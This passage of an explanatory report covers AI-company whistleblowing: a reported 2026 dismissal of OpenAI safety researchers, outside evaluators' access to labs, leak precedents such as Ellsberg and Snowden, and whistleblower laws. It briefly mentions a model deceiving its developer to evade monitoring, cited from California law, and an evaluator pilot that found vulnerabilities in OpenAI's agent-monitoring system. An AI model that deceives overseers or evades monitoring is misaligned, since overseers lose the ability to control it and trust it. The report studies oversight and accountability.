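3. It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts.

In a passage Mowshowitz reproduced, they also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

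OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable, and promised to keep working with outside assessors.

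| Disputed point | The researchers' side | OpenAI's side | Not publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of The Information's story | None of the three; Greenblatt also denies it | It investigated the leak, but its statements do not accuse any of the three of being the source | Who the source was |
| Sensitive information | They shared none with anyone outside the company | They broke clear policies on handling it | Which information, and what they did with it |
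| Use of Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | What the deleted messages said |
| Wang and the executive's email | One accidental opening, which she reported | The access itself was not a problem | What she did wrong in OpenAI's view |
| Motive | The company put its near-term interests ahead of safety | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | How managers reached the decision |

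Greenblatt told the Journal that he took confidentiality very seriously and never shared such information with reporters. His and the researchers' denials support each other only slightly, because all four have a strong interest in being believed.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence too. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that a researcher leaked. If 90% of leakers use disappearing messages and 60% of other researchers do, finding them raises that chance to only about 14%. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers, so deleting them left both sides with less evidence.

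Mowshowitz quoted former OpenAI staff who were sceptical of the company. Girish Sastry said that OpenAI often gave vague explanations and waited for people to forget. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to suspect a pretext, given OpenAI's record, but accepted that the company might have good legal or ethical reasons for withholding details. He also noted that the earlier case was different because Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him explicitly what he had done.

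OpenAI may be protecting the former employees' privacy as well as its own interests by saying so little, but this keeps their colleagues from learning what to avoid. Korbak said that people still at the company had become afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. By late November, OpenAI had not publicly explained further, and Mowshowitz could still describe the official reason only as some form of inappropriate sharing.

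### Was talking to an evaluator a unilateral act?

The case for calling it unilateral is based on the private channel and what may have been shared there. OpenAI's rules forbid staff from setting up unauthorised communication channels, and nobody at the company could review what the researchers wrote on Signal. An employee who removes secrets from a document before sharing it also relies on her own judgment of what is secret.

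If ten employees each share one such document and each has a 5% chance of missing a sensitive detail, there is a 40% chance that at least one detail gets out. A second reader who caught four in five of those mistakes would reduce that chance to about 10%. Balesni had authority to speak to Greenblatt, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone else checked the version he sent.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI had approved the contact. It invited METR in, chose Korbak to deal with METR and let him talk to Greenblatt on its own Slack. Balesni and his colleagues took their proposal to a board member and an executive instead of going to the press. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to people who might otherwise act alone. An evaluator can't do its job if employees must treat every unscripted conversation with it as a leak. But permission to talk to an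 evaluator about an incident does not cover the design of a new model or make every messaging app acceptable.

The rules may not have clearly defined what was allowed. The researchers wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", and Aschenbrenner had said something similar two years earlier about sending drafts to outsiders. In both cases the company invoked policy against employees who had relied on custom. When custom and written rules differ, a manager can tolerate a practice for months and then punish it after a damaging story. OpenAI says its policies were clear. If so, it could publish the relevant rule without revealing anything private about the three people it dismissed.

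None of these descriptions covers everything that happened. On the public evidence, OpenAI had approved Korbak's contact with METR and, by Balesni's account, Balesni's contact with Greenblatt, but it had not approved the use of Signal. Outsiders don't know whether the messages contained secrets. That question matters most for the unilateralist's curse, because a design passed to one person could reach every rival, whereas using an unapproved app doesn't by itself harm anyone outside the company. If the messages contained only incident logs and safety arguments, this was an approved consultation that breached procedure. If either man passed on a confidential design, he acted unilaterally, whatever his job was.

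Wang's case is different because, by her account, the stated reason was access to an executive's email, not contact with an evaluator. Nothing in the public record supports calling her a leaker.

### Approved routes to evaluators

OpenAI had already tried giving outsiders access during the summer. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the two researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary.

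Anthropic went further on 15 October and announced what it called "employee-like access" for six METR staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the six received internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* says Anthropic encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Groups at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

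OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators followed in November. Their terms vary, and two of them differ sharply from Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, summer 2026 | Two researchers, accompanied on site, using devices that never left the premises | Some technical staff | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
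| Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal tools | Staff encouraged to share, except on certain subjects | No prior approval; limited redactions, which METR may describe |
| OpenAI with Apollo, announced November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Information from staff needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
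| OpenAI with Transluce, from December 2026 | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Researchers approved in advance | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may ask for redactions |

Apollo's rule about staff who are not on the approved list matters most to an employee with a warning. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if she approaches the evaluators, they must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her. The company may therefore learn who she is before anyone has examined her evidence. This makes the route nearly useless to an employee who fears retaliation, though it might not trouble one who wants to clarify a test result.

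Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, added that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators may ask to meet more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will report the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to that committee. The committee can read what the public can't, and it is outside the management, though still part of the organisation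 under review. In his November review of the agreements, Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Companies fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, and an evaluator with access to several companies is an attractive target for thieves. METR said in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access only to public models, and had later probed its systems. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Each evaluator therefore needs strong security of its own.

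Anthropic made its exception for model architectures because of this fear, saying that such information had a high risk of leaking. But a model's architecture may determine whether anyone can read its reasoning, which was the concern of the researchers OpenAI dismissed. An Anthropic employee with the same concern could not simply give METR the design. Anthropic could let her describe how the design affects monitoring without explaining how it works, and let METR test her claim on the model.

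## National-security whistleblowers as precedents

Leaks of government secrets have a longer history than leaks from AI companies, so there is more evidence of what they lead to. The best-documented cases are Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers to the New York Times in 1971, and Edward Snowden, who disclosed American surveillance programmes in 2013. Both men had to decide whether to disclose before they could know if it would do any good.

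### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Ellsberg was a defence analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon. He had spent time in Vietnam and worked on the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of American involvement in the war. According to the history site Bunk, he said the papers showed four presidents reassuring the public while their officials made gloomy estimates and planned to escalate. He knew what the documents contained but not what publishing them would achieve. On his web page *Pentagon Papers*, he recalls looking for actions with "some (not necessarily great) chance of being helpful".

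Ellsberg first tried people with the authority to act. In November 1969 he began giving the study to William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In August 1970 he urged Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to read it, according to LSU Law's *The Daniel Ellsberg Pentagon Papers Trial A Chronology*. By December Fulbright's aide had ruled out public hearings, as Ellsberg recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*. In March 1971 Ellsberg turned to the Times reporter Neil Sheehan.

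Senator Fulbright's refusal to release the Pentagon Papers was poor evidence that publishing them would harm the country. He feared reprisals from the White House, and his aide thought the public had lost interest in the war. Ellsberg therefore had little reason to defer to them, just as an AI employee has little reason to defer to colleagues who stay silent out of fear.

Ellsberg gave the Times most of the study but kept back the volumes on diplomatic negotiations to avoid disrupting peace talks. According to The Intercept (2023), he did not fully control the handover because Sheehan lied to him. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn't you go to prison to help end this war?* describes how reporters then studied the papers for two months in a New York hotel while the newspaper's leaders debated whether to publish. The first article appeared on 13 June 1971. A court halted the series two days later, but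 the Washington Post and eventually 17 other newspapers printed parts of the study. The Supreme Court overturned the injunctions on 30 June.

Prosecutors charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Officials had said the leak would endanger troops, but Delmas found no evidence that it did. It is also hard to show that the leak shortened the war, which lasted until 1975. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, R. W. Apple, an editor at the Times, thought the leak had not changed how the government conducts its business. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), thinks most Americans now believe Ellsberg did the right thing. If so, their reason is probably the deception he exposed more than any effect on the fighting.

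### Would the principle of conformity have stopped him?

Bostrom and colleagues ask what Ellsberg would have done if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers. Most of them presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good, so he would have had to keep quiet. Deferring to existing law, which they also suggest, would have stopped him too. But he had already largely followed their other suggestion, sharing evidence and reasoning, by spending a year and a half talking to members of Congress. Since their principle does not forbid acting alone, it might have delayed Ellsberg without stopping him.

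The 2013 version of the paper uses his case to raise a further objection, that conformity may help groups that are already too powerful. Bostrom and colleagues draw a comparison with a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss can wreck by withdrawing. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. Officials who share an embarrassing secret can be in a similar position, since their agreement to keep it protects them at the public's expense.

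Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. But he would still have had to guess how people would vote on documents they had never seen. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people may overestimate how far others share their views. Someone who misjudges the value of a leak is therefore likely to misjudge the vote. Asking Fulbright and Kissinger was a better test, because they could disagree with him.

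### Snowden and the disputed record

Snowden had worked for the CIA and was a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. His documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but it was uncertain whether this was legal. A secret court had approved the programme, and after the leak two federal judges reached opposite conclusions. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection, and Congress ended it in that form. Snowden also revealed methods of foreign surveillance, and his legal case for disclosing those was weaker.

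Whether Snowden complained internally before leaking is disputed. In 2014 he said he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The NSA said it had found no record of a complaint and released one email, in which he asked its lawyers how presidential orders rank against laws. Spoken complaints might have left no record. Delmas assumes he did not complain internally but argues that he had good reason to think it would be useless.

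Snowden let journalists choose what to publish. Delmas calls this "quite exemplary", because they edited the material carefully. The political theorist Rahul Sagar disagrees. In *Against Moral Absolutism* (Sagar, 2015), he writes that Snowden was angry when the Washington Post sought legal advice, and that the journalist Glenn Greenwald pressed the Guardian to publish without hearing the government's objections. Walzer thinks the Guardian and the Washington Post were suitable recipients but criticises Snowden for also sharing information with the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.

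Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he found asylum in Russia. The extent of the harm from his leak is still uncertain. Delmas points out that nobody had confirmed official claims that China and Russia would obtain the documents. Sagar replies that silence proves little, because an intelligence agency does not want to announce which plots it can no longer follow, and terrorists do not want to admit that the agency had outwitted them. Anyone who judges a leak by its known consequences may therefore miss some of the harm.

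### A failed official route and a harmful leak

Thomas Drake, an NSA official, tried the approved channels before Snowden did. He complained about domestic surveillance to his superiors, the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department, and the House and Senate intelligence committees. The surveillance continued, and four years later he gave unclassified documents to the press. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges just before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under a computer-misuse law.

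Drake was charged after he had gone to a newspaper, so his case does not prove that the government prosecutes people for using official channels. But three other NSA whistleblowers used lawful routes, and Delmas reports that the FBI harassed them as well. When an agency treats people this way, their colleagues also learn that a leak may be the only effective step. Snowden could judge the official route by what had happened to others who had tried it.

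In 2003, senior officials in the Bush administration revealed to journalists that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. They wanted to discredit her husband, Joe Wilson, who had found no evidence that Iraq had bought uranium ore in Niger. The leak is widely thought to have done harm. It endangered Plame and told the public nothing it needed to know. The unilateralist's curse does not explain the case well, because the officials were not trying to serve the common good. The case shows that people in power also leak, and may do so to punish a critic.

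Chelsea Manning is a better example of the risk from a well-meaning leaker. As an army analyst in Iraq, she told a superior that Iraqi police had detained people over pamphlets about corruption, and he told her to drop it. She failed to reach the New York Times and in 2010 sent some 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks. They included a video of an American helicopter killing civilians and diplomatic cables that identified people who had spoken to US officials in confidence. No one person could have checked so many documents for names. Delmas says the leak does not appear to have harmed military personnel, but prosecutors argued that it put some of the diplomats' sources at risk of violence or prison. A military court sentenced Manning to 35 years, of which she served about seven.

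### Who may reveal a state secret?

Walzer calls such disclosures "moral risk-taking". Officials also decide under uncertainty, but voters have given them that responsibility, and they have analysts to advise them and colleagues watching them. A whistleblower usually decides alone, and the public cannot tell whether she is "a good worrier". Walzer thinks her conscience may justify refusing to fight in a war, but not a decision that affects large numbers of other people. Only her fellow citizens can judge her, and they can do so only after she has acted.

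Walzer counts a whistleblower's act as civil disobedience only if she tries her superiors first, acts openly and chooses recipients she has reason to trust. He would still punish her, because fear of punishment makes people think hard, but less severely the worse the secret she reveals. This matters for the unilateralist's curse because the prospect of punishment can deter a mistaken leak, whereas a public verdict after publication comes too late to prevent it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Secret Sharers* (2018) records that the political scientist Peter Feaver thought Walzer too ready to defend whistleblowing, while Allison Stanger criticised him from the other side.

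Sagar's argument is closer to the curse. He writes that the leaker acts for citizens who "have not authorized him", so the leaker's warrant is weak and his actions should be modest. In *Democratic Platitudes*, Sagar adds that the leaker must be confident that fellow citizens will not regret a "unilateral and irreversible move". Suppose a leak reveals a new way of spying on Russia's leaders, and the public, after a long debate, approves of it. The Russians already know about the method by then, so the spying that the public approved is no longer possible.

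But Sagar does not reject all leaks. Judges and legislators depend on the executive for information, so he thinks unauthorised disclosures are the main way for concealed wrongdoing to come to light. Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar's book, lists the five conditions under which he would allow one:

1. It reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. The evidence is clear and convincing.
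3. It does not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety.
4. It is as limited in scope and scale as possible.
5. The leaker acts openly, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

Aftergood thought Snowden appeared to meet most or all of these conditions. Sagar thought he had no evidence of abuse, disclosed too much and disclosed it in the wrong way. Because two specialists applied the same list to the same leak and reached opposite verdicts, the list is a weak check on a leaker's private judgement. They disagreed partly about the law. Scheuerman (2015), in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"*, objected that Snowden's central claim was that the programmes were illegal. The appeals court's ruling that May on telephone records supports Scheuerman on that programme, but not on foreign surveillance.

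Aftergood also thinks Sagar gives up on official review too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, a US government panel that hears appeals against classification completely overturned 27% of the decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41%. Reviewers inside a government can therefore correct excessive secrecy if they are independent of the office that imposed it.

Delmas calls illegal disclosure of state secrets "political vigilantism". She distinguishes it from treason because whistleblowers break secrecy to challenge how officials use their power, rather than to weaken the institutions that protect the state. She considers such disclosure normally wrong in a democracy, because citizens have decided together who controls state secrets. She makes an exception for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing or policies the public ought to debate, because keeping these secret undermines officials'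 claim to act for the public. Delmas responds to the complaint that leaks reduce trust in government by arguing that trust is worth having only when the government deserves it.

Sagar and Delmas are closer if one distinguishes revealing that a programme exists from revealing its methods. Voters cannot debate a surveillance programme they have never heard of, but they seldom need to know which software flaw it exploits. Sagar accepts that revealing the collection of Americans' telephone records might be justifiable, but not revealing the methods behind it. His argument about irreversible choices is strongest against revealing methods, and Delmas's argument about public debate gives little support for doing so.

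### How far the analogy with AI companies holds

The argument about democratic authority is much weaker for a company. Elected legislatures passed the laws that protect trade secrets, but no voter chose the executives who decide what to build, so they have no more public mandate than a researcher who leaks. Sagar's argument about irreversibility still applies fully, because once a leaked training method spreads to rivals, the public cannot later choose to keep it secret.

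The evidence in an AI case is usually less conclusive. Ellsberg could prove with documents what officials had written. He still had to guess what publication would do, but an AI researcher who fears a future model must also guess whether the danger is real. In the earlier example of five employees, evidence good enough to halve the size of their errors would cut the chance of a harmful publication from 57.8% to 10.9%. A researcher with only a forecast would also struggle to meet Sagar's first two conditions, because there may be no law against the model and her evidence of danger may be far from clear.

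An AI company employee may have a better case for whistleblowing if the company is breaking its own public promises. Walzer describes "mission creep", in which a military operation that Congress approved turns into a different one without the public's knowledge. An AI company could likewise publish a safety policy and then quietly stop following it. An employee could document this without having to predict a catastrophe.

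The Pentagon Papers were mostly history, and nobody could use them to build a weapon. Some AI secrets are more like the hydrogen-bomb design that *The Progressive* published. The magazine's staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the bomb. Leaking a model's weights or a method of defeating its safeguards would carry a similar risk. Times reporters spent two months reviewing the Pentagon Papers, which was a safeguard for a history of the war, but such a review would offer less protection for a technical document whose dangers the reporters could not recognise.

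An AI insider who speaks out usually risks her job and shares, not decades in prison, although stealing trade secrets can be a crime. The threat of prison probably deters many people from leaking state secrets. *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers* (2014) counts only sixteen national-security leak and whistleblowing cases in about a decade, when millions of Americans held security clearances. The count doesn't cover all leaking, since Washington officials often talk to reporters anonymously. Still, an AI employee who faces a milder penalty may need to correct more deliberately for the unilateralist's curse, unless fear of losing her shares already restrains her.

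### If a government took over

These differences would shrink if a government took control of frontier AI work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a single project under the US government. She suggests the Defense Production Act might let the president direct companies' work without formally nationalising them, though lawyers dispute how far that power extends.

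A researcher who had worked under a confidentiality agreement might then need a security clearance, and a leak could bring charges under the Espionage Act. She could no longer take classified evidence to an ordinary outside evaluator or a state attorney general. Her employer would also have a stronger claim to her obedience, because elected officials would be responsible for the project. Fewer people could check her forecast of danger, which would be no more certain than before.

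Many of the staff would probably be contractors. In 2013 Congress created a pilot scheme, made permanent in 2016, to protect government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A forecast of AI catastrophe may fail that test. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the government's Office of Special Counsel calls legal protection for internal dissent channels "untested". A larger gap, which Delmas described in 2015, was that the contractor protections excluded intelligence workers. Congress has since given these workers some protection when they report through approved channels, but an AI researcher's rights could still depend on which agency ran the project.

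Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints rather than just record them. She models it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews technical objections. A representative could present the case to keep the complainant anonymous, and the complainant could appeal the result. Drake could complain to several official bodies but had no such process. As with a report to a regulator, other experts would judge the evidence before anyone acted on it.

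Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of staff could halt the training of a model at once, with longer pauses needing approval from increasingly senior people. If each of 200 employees had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping work in a given month, there would be an 87% chance of at least one mistaken halt. But the expected number is only two, so if each lasted an hour before a manager reviewed it, the project would lose about two hours a month. She accepts that saboteurs might abuse the power, and suggests as an alternative that staff could request a pause and get a quick decision.

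## What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report that someone has broken the law. An employee at an AI company may instead worry about something that no law forbids, such as training a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

### The gap that the Right to Warn letter described

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and 11 others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 13 signatories, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory still employed at either company. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

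The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, the signatories wrote, "because they focus on illegal activity". They asked companies to commit to four things:

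1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

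The fourth request goes furthest. The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, but said they should be free to go public until one existed. This is a reasonable rule for when staff should defer to such a process, though each employee would have to judge for herself whether it was adequate or had failed.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A 2016 federal law has a similar limit. It lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation. According to LawAI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed more protection.

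### Four sets of rules

| Law | Who it covers | Belief required | Who may receive a report | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another covered employee able to investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
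| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors and former staff, among others | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and concerns a breach | The employer, a public authority or, in limited cases, the public | Interim relief and compensation |
| New York's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws | Employees; New York also covers former employees and many contractors | A reasonable belief (New York) or good-faith belief (Illinois) that there is a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs |
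| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Reasonable belief in a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the US attorney general, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

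SB 53 partly closes the gap because it protects reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Counsel Stack, *Whistleblower Protections*, 2026). The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as evading its developer's control.

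California's AI safety law covers few employees, because the definition reproduced by FindLaw includes only those whose responsibilities include "critical safety incidents". One such incident, described in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that the definition leaves out thousands of junior staff as well as freelancers, outside partners and board members. The law also protects reports that a company has breached the act itself, which the article overlooks when it describes the law as covering only injuries, deaths and forecasts of disaster. Employees outside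 the safety team can report such a breach under California's general whistleblower law.

The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive is about illegality too, but the Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so evidence of an uncontrolled danger may also be evidence of a breach. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. These rights mainly help staff in Europe, because each EU country enforces them through its own law.

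New York's and Illinois's general whistleblower laws protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and an employee does not have to foresee 50 casualties to be protected. In New York, employees are normally expected to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger. Once the two states' frontier AI laws apply, breaking them would also count as illegal conduct under the general laws.

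If an AI company has a federal contract, the law protecting contractors' staff may cover employees who report a danger to members of Congress. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that the order leaves employees' protections intact but may confuse managers who learn that an employee has been talking to Congress.

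### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would ban retaliation against whistleblowers, including threats, blacklisting and harassment as well as dismissal, even after they have left the company (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would also stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against protected reports or forcing disputes about retaliation into private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, it would not offer rewards for tips.

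In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)).

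Under unanimous consent, one senator can block a bill. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked many bills this way in one week. The procedure is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 senators independently had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a good bill, the chance that at least one would object would be 63%.

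The Senate had also not begun to debate the defence bill by early November, because a vote to start had failed 50–46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Later in November, lawmakers were still circulating text on chip exports to add to it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a supporter would have to introduce it again.

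Congress could also weaken state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. An employee in California can now report a breach of SB 53, but that right would cover less if weaker federal duties replaced the act. In November, one of the package's authors was reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules.

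### How hard retaliation is to prove

A dismissed employee rarely has her managers' messages about her. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister in retaliation for her objections.

The federal bill would make such cases easier to prove, because an employee would have to show only that her report was a contributing factor in how she was treated. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to add a presumption that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. California has a similar rule. The presumption would help an employee whose managers invented a reason for punishing her, but employers would also have to defend every justified dismissal that happened to follow a report within that period.

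An employee who can prove retaliation still loses if the law does not cover her. Gitau and colleagues cite the law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress later closed that gap, but the AI bill may have a similar one. It may not cover someone at an independent evaluator such as METR who finds that a developer has misreported its test results, because she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also could not have relied on the bill to protect messages to METR, because the outside bodies it lists do not include private evaluators.

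Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could cite almost anything it had done as one. The law for federal employees has protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" for decades without this extra test.

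The remedies may also be too small. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. If half is equity and a court counts only cash, double back pay for a year out of work is $557,000, the same as the engineer's ordinary pay. Courts have not settled whether unvested shares count. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill, adding fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and giving temporary protection to employees whose visas depend on the company.

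In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting even when a court would not enforce the agreements, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Because of this deterrent effect, the SEC's rule against contracts that impede reports to it applies even if a contract has not silenced anyone. One company paid an $18 million penalty under that rule in the 2024 financial year. The AI bill has no equivalent rule.

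### The case for confidentiality

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers must weigh useful disclosures against companies' legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Companies have good reason to worry about copies of a model's design outside their control, since officials can also lose or leak files. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might also file a report to make the dismissal look like retaliation.

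These are good arguments for limiting who may receive a report, as SB 53 and the federal bill do, but not for keeping officials uninformed. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a rival cannot obtain them through a records request. Confidentiality is a much stronger reason not to protect disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if the employee reasonably believed that a report would be futile. A court can check whether a regulator ignored a report, but the futility condition leaves much of the decision to the employee's own judgement.

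### How good are the companies' own channels?

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must give an employee who uses the channel monthly updates on its investigation, and every quarter it must share reports with officers and directors, except any she accuses of wrongdoing. With the monthly updates, she can see whether anyone is acting on her warning, which helps her judge whether to take it further.

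The published evidence about company channels is not encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes oversight, audit and risk culture, was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance practice from any of the 12 would have scored 75%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

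An internal warning needs to reach somebody who can challenge the people in charge of a launch. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company may handle complaints better or worse than its score suggests.

Vague policies also weaken the legal protection. An employee can report that her company has broken its own framework only if the framework contains a promise specific enough to break. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development.

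### How many mistaken reports to accept

A protected route to a public body lets an employee have other people test her judgement before anyone acts on it. The law must also set a standard for her evidence, and none of the laws in the table requires her to be right. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the federal bill as requiring only good faith, but the bill's text requires reasonable grounds for her belief, which an honest employee may lack.

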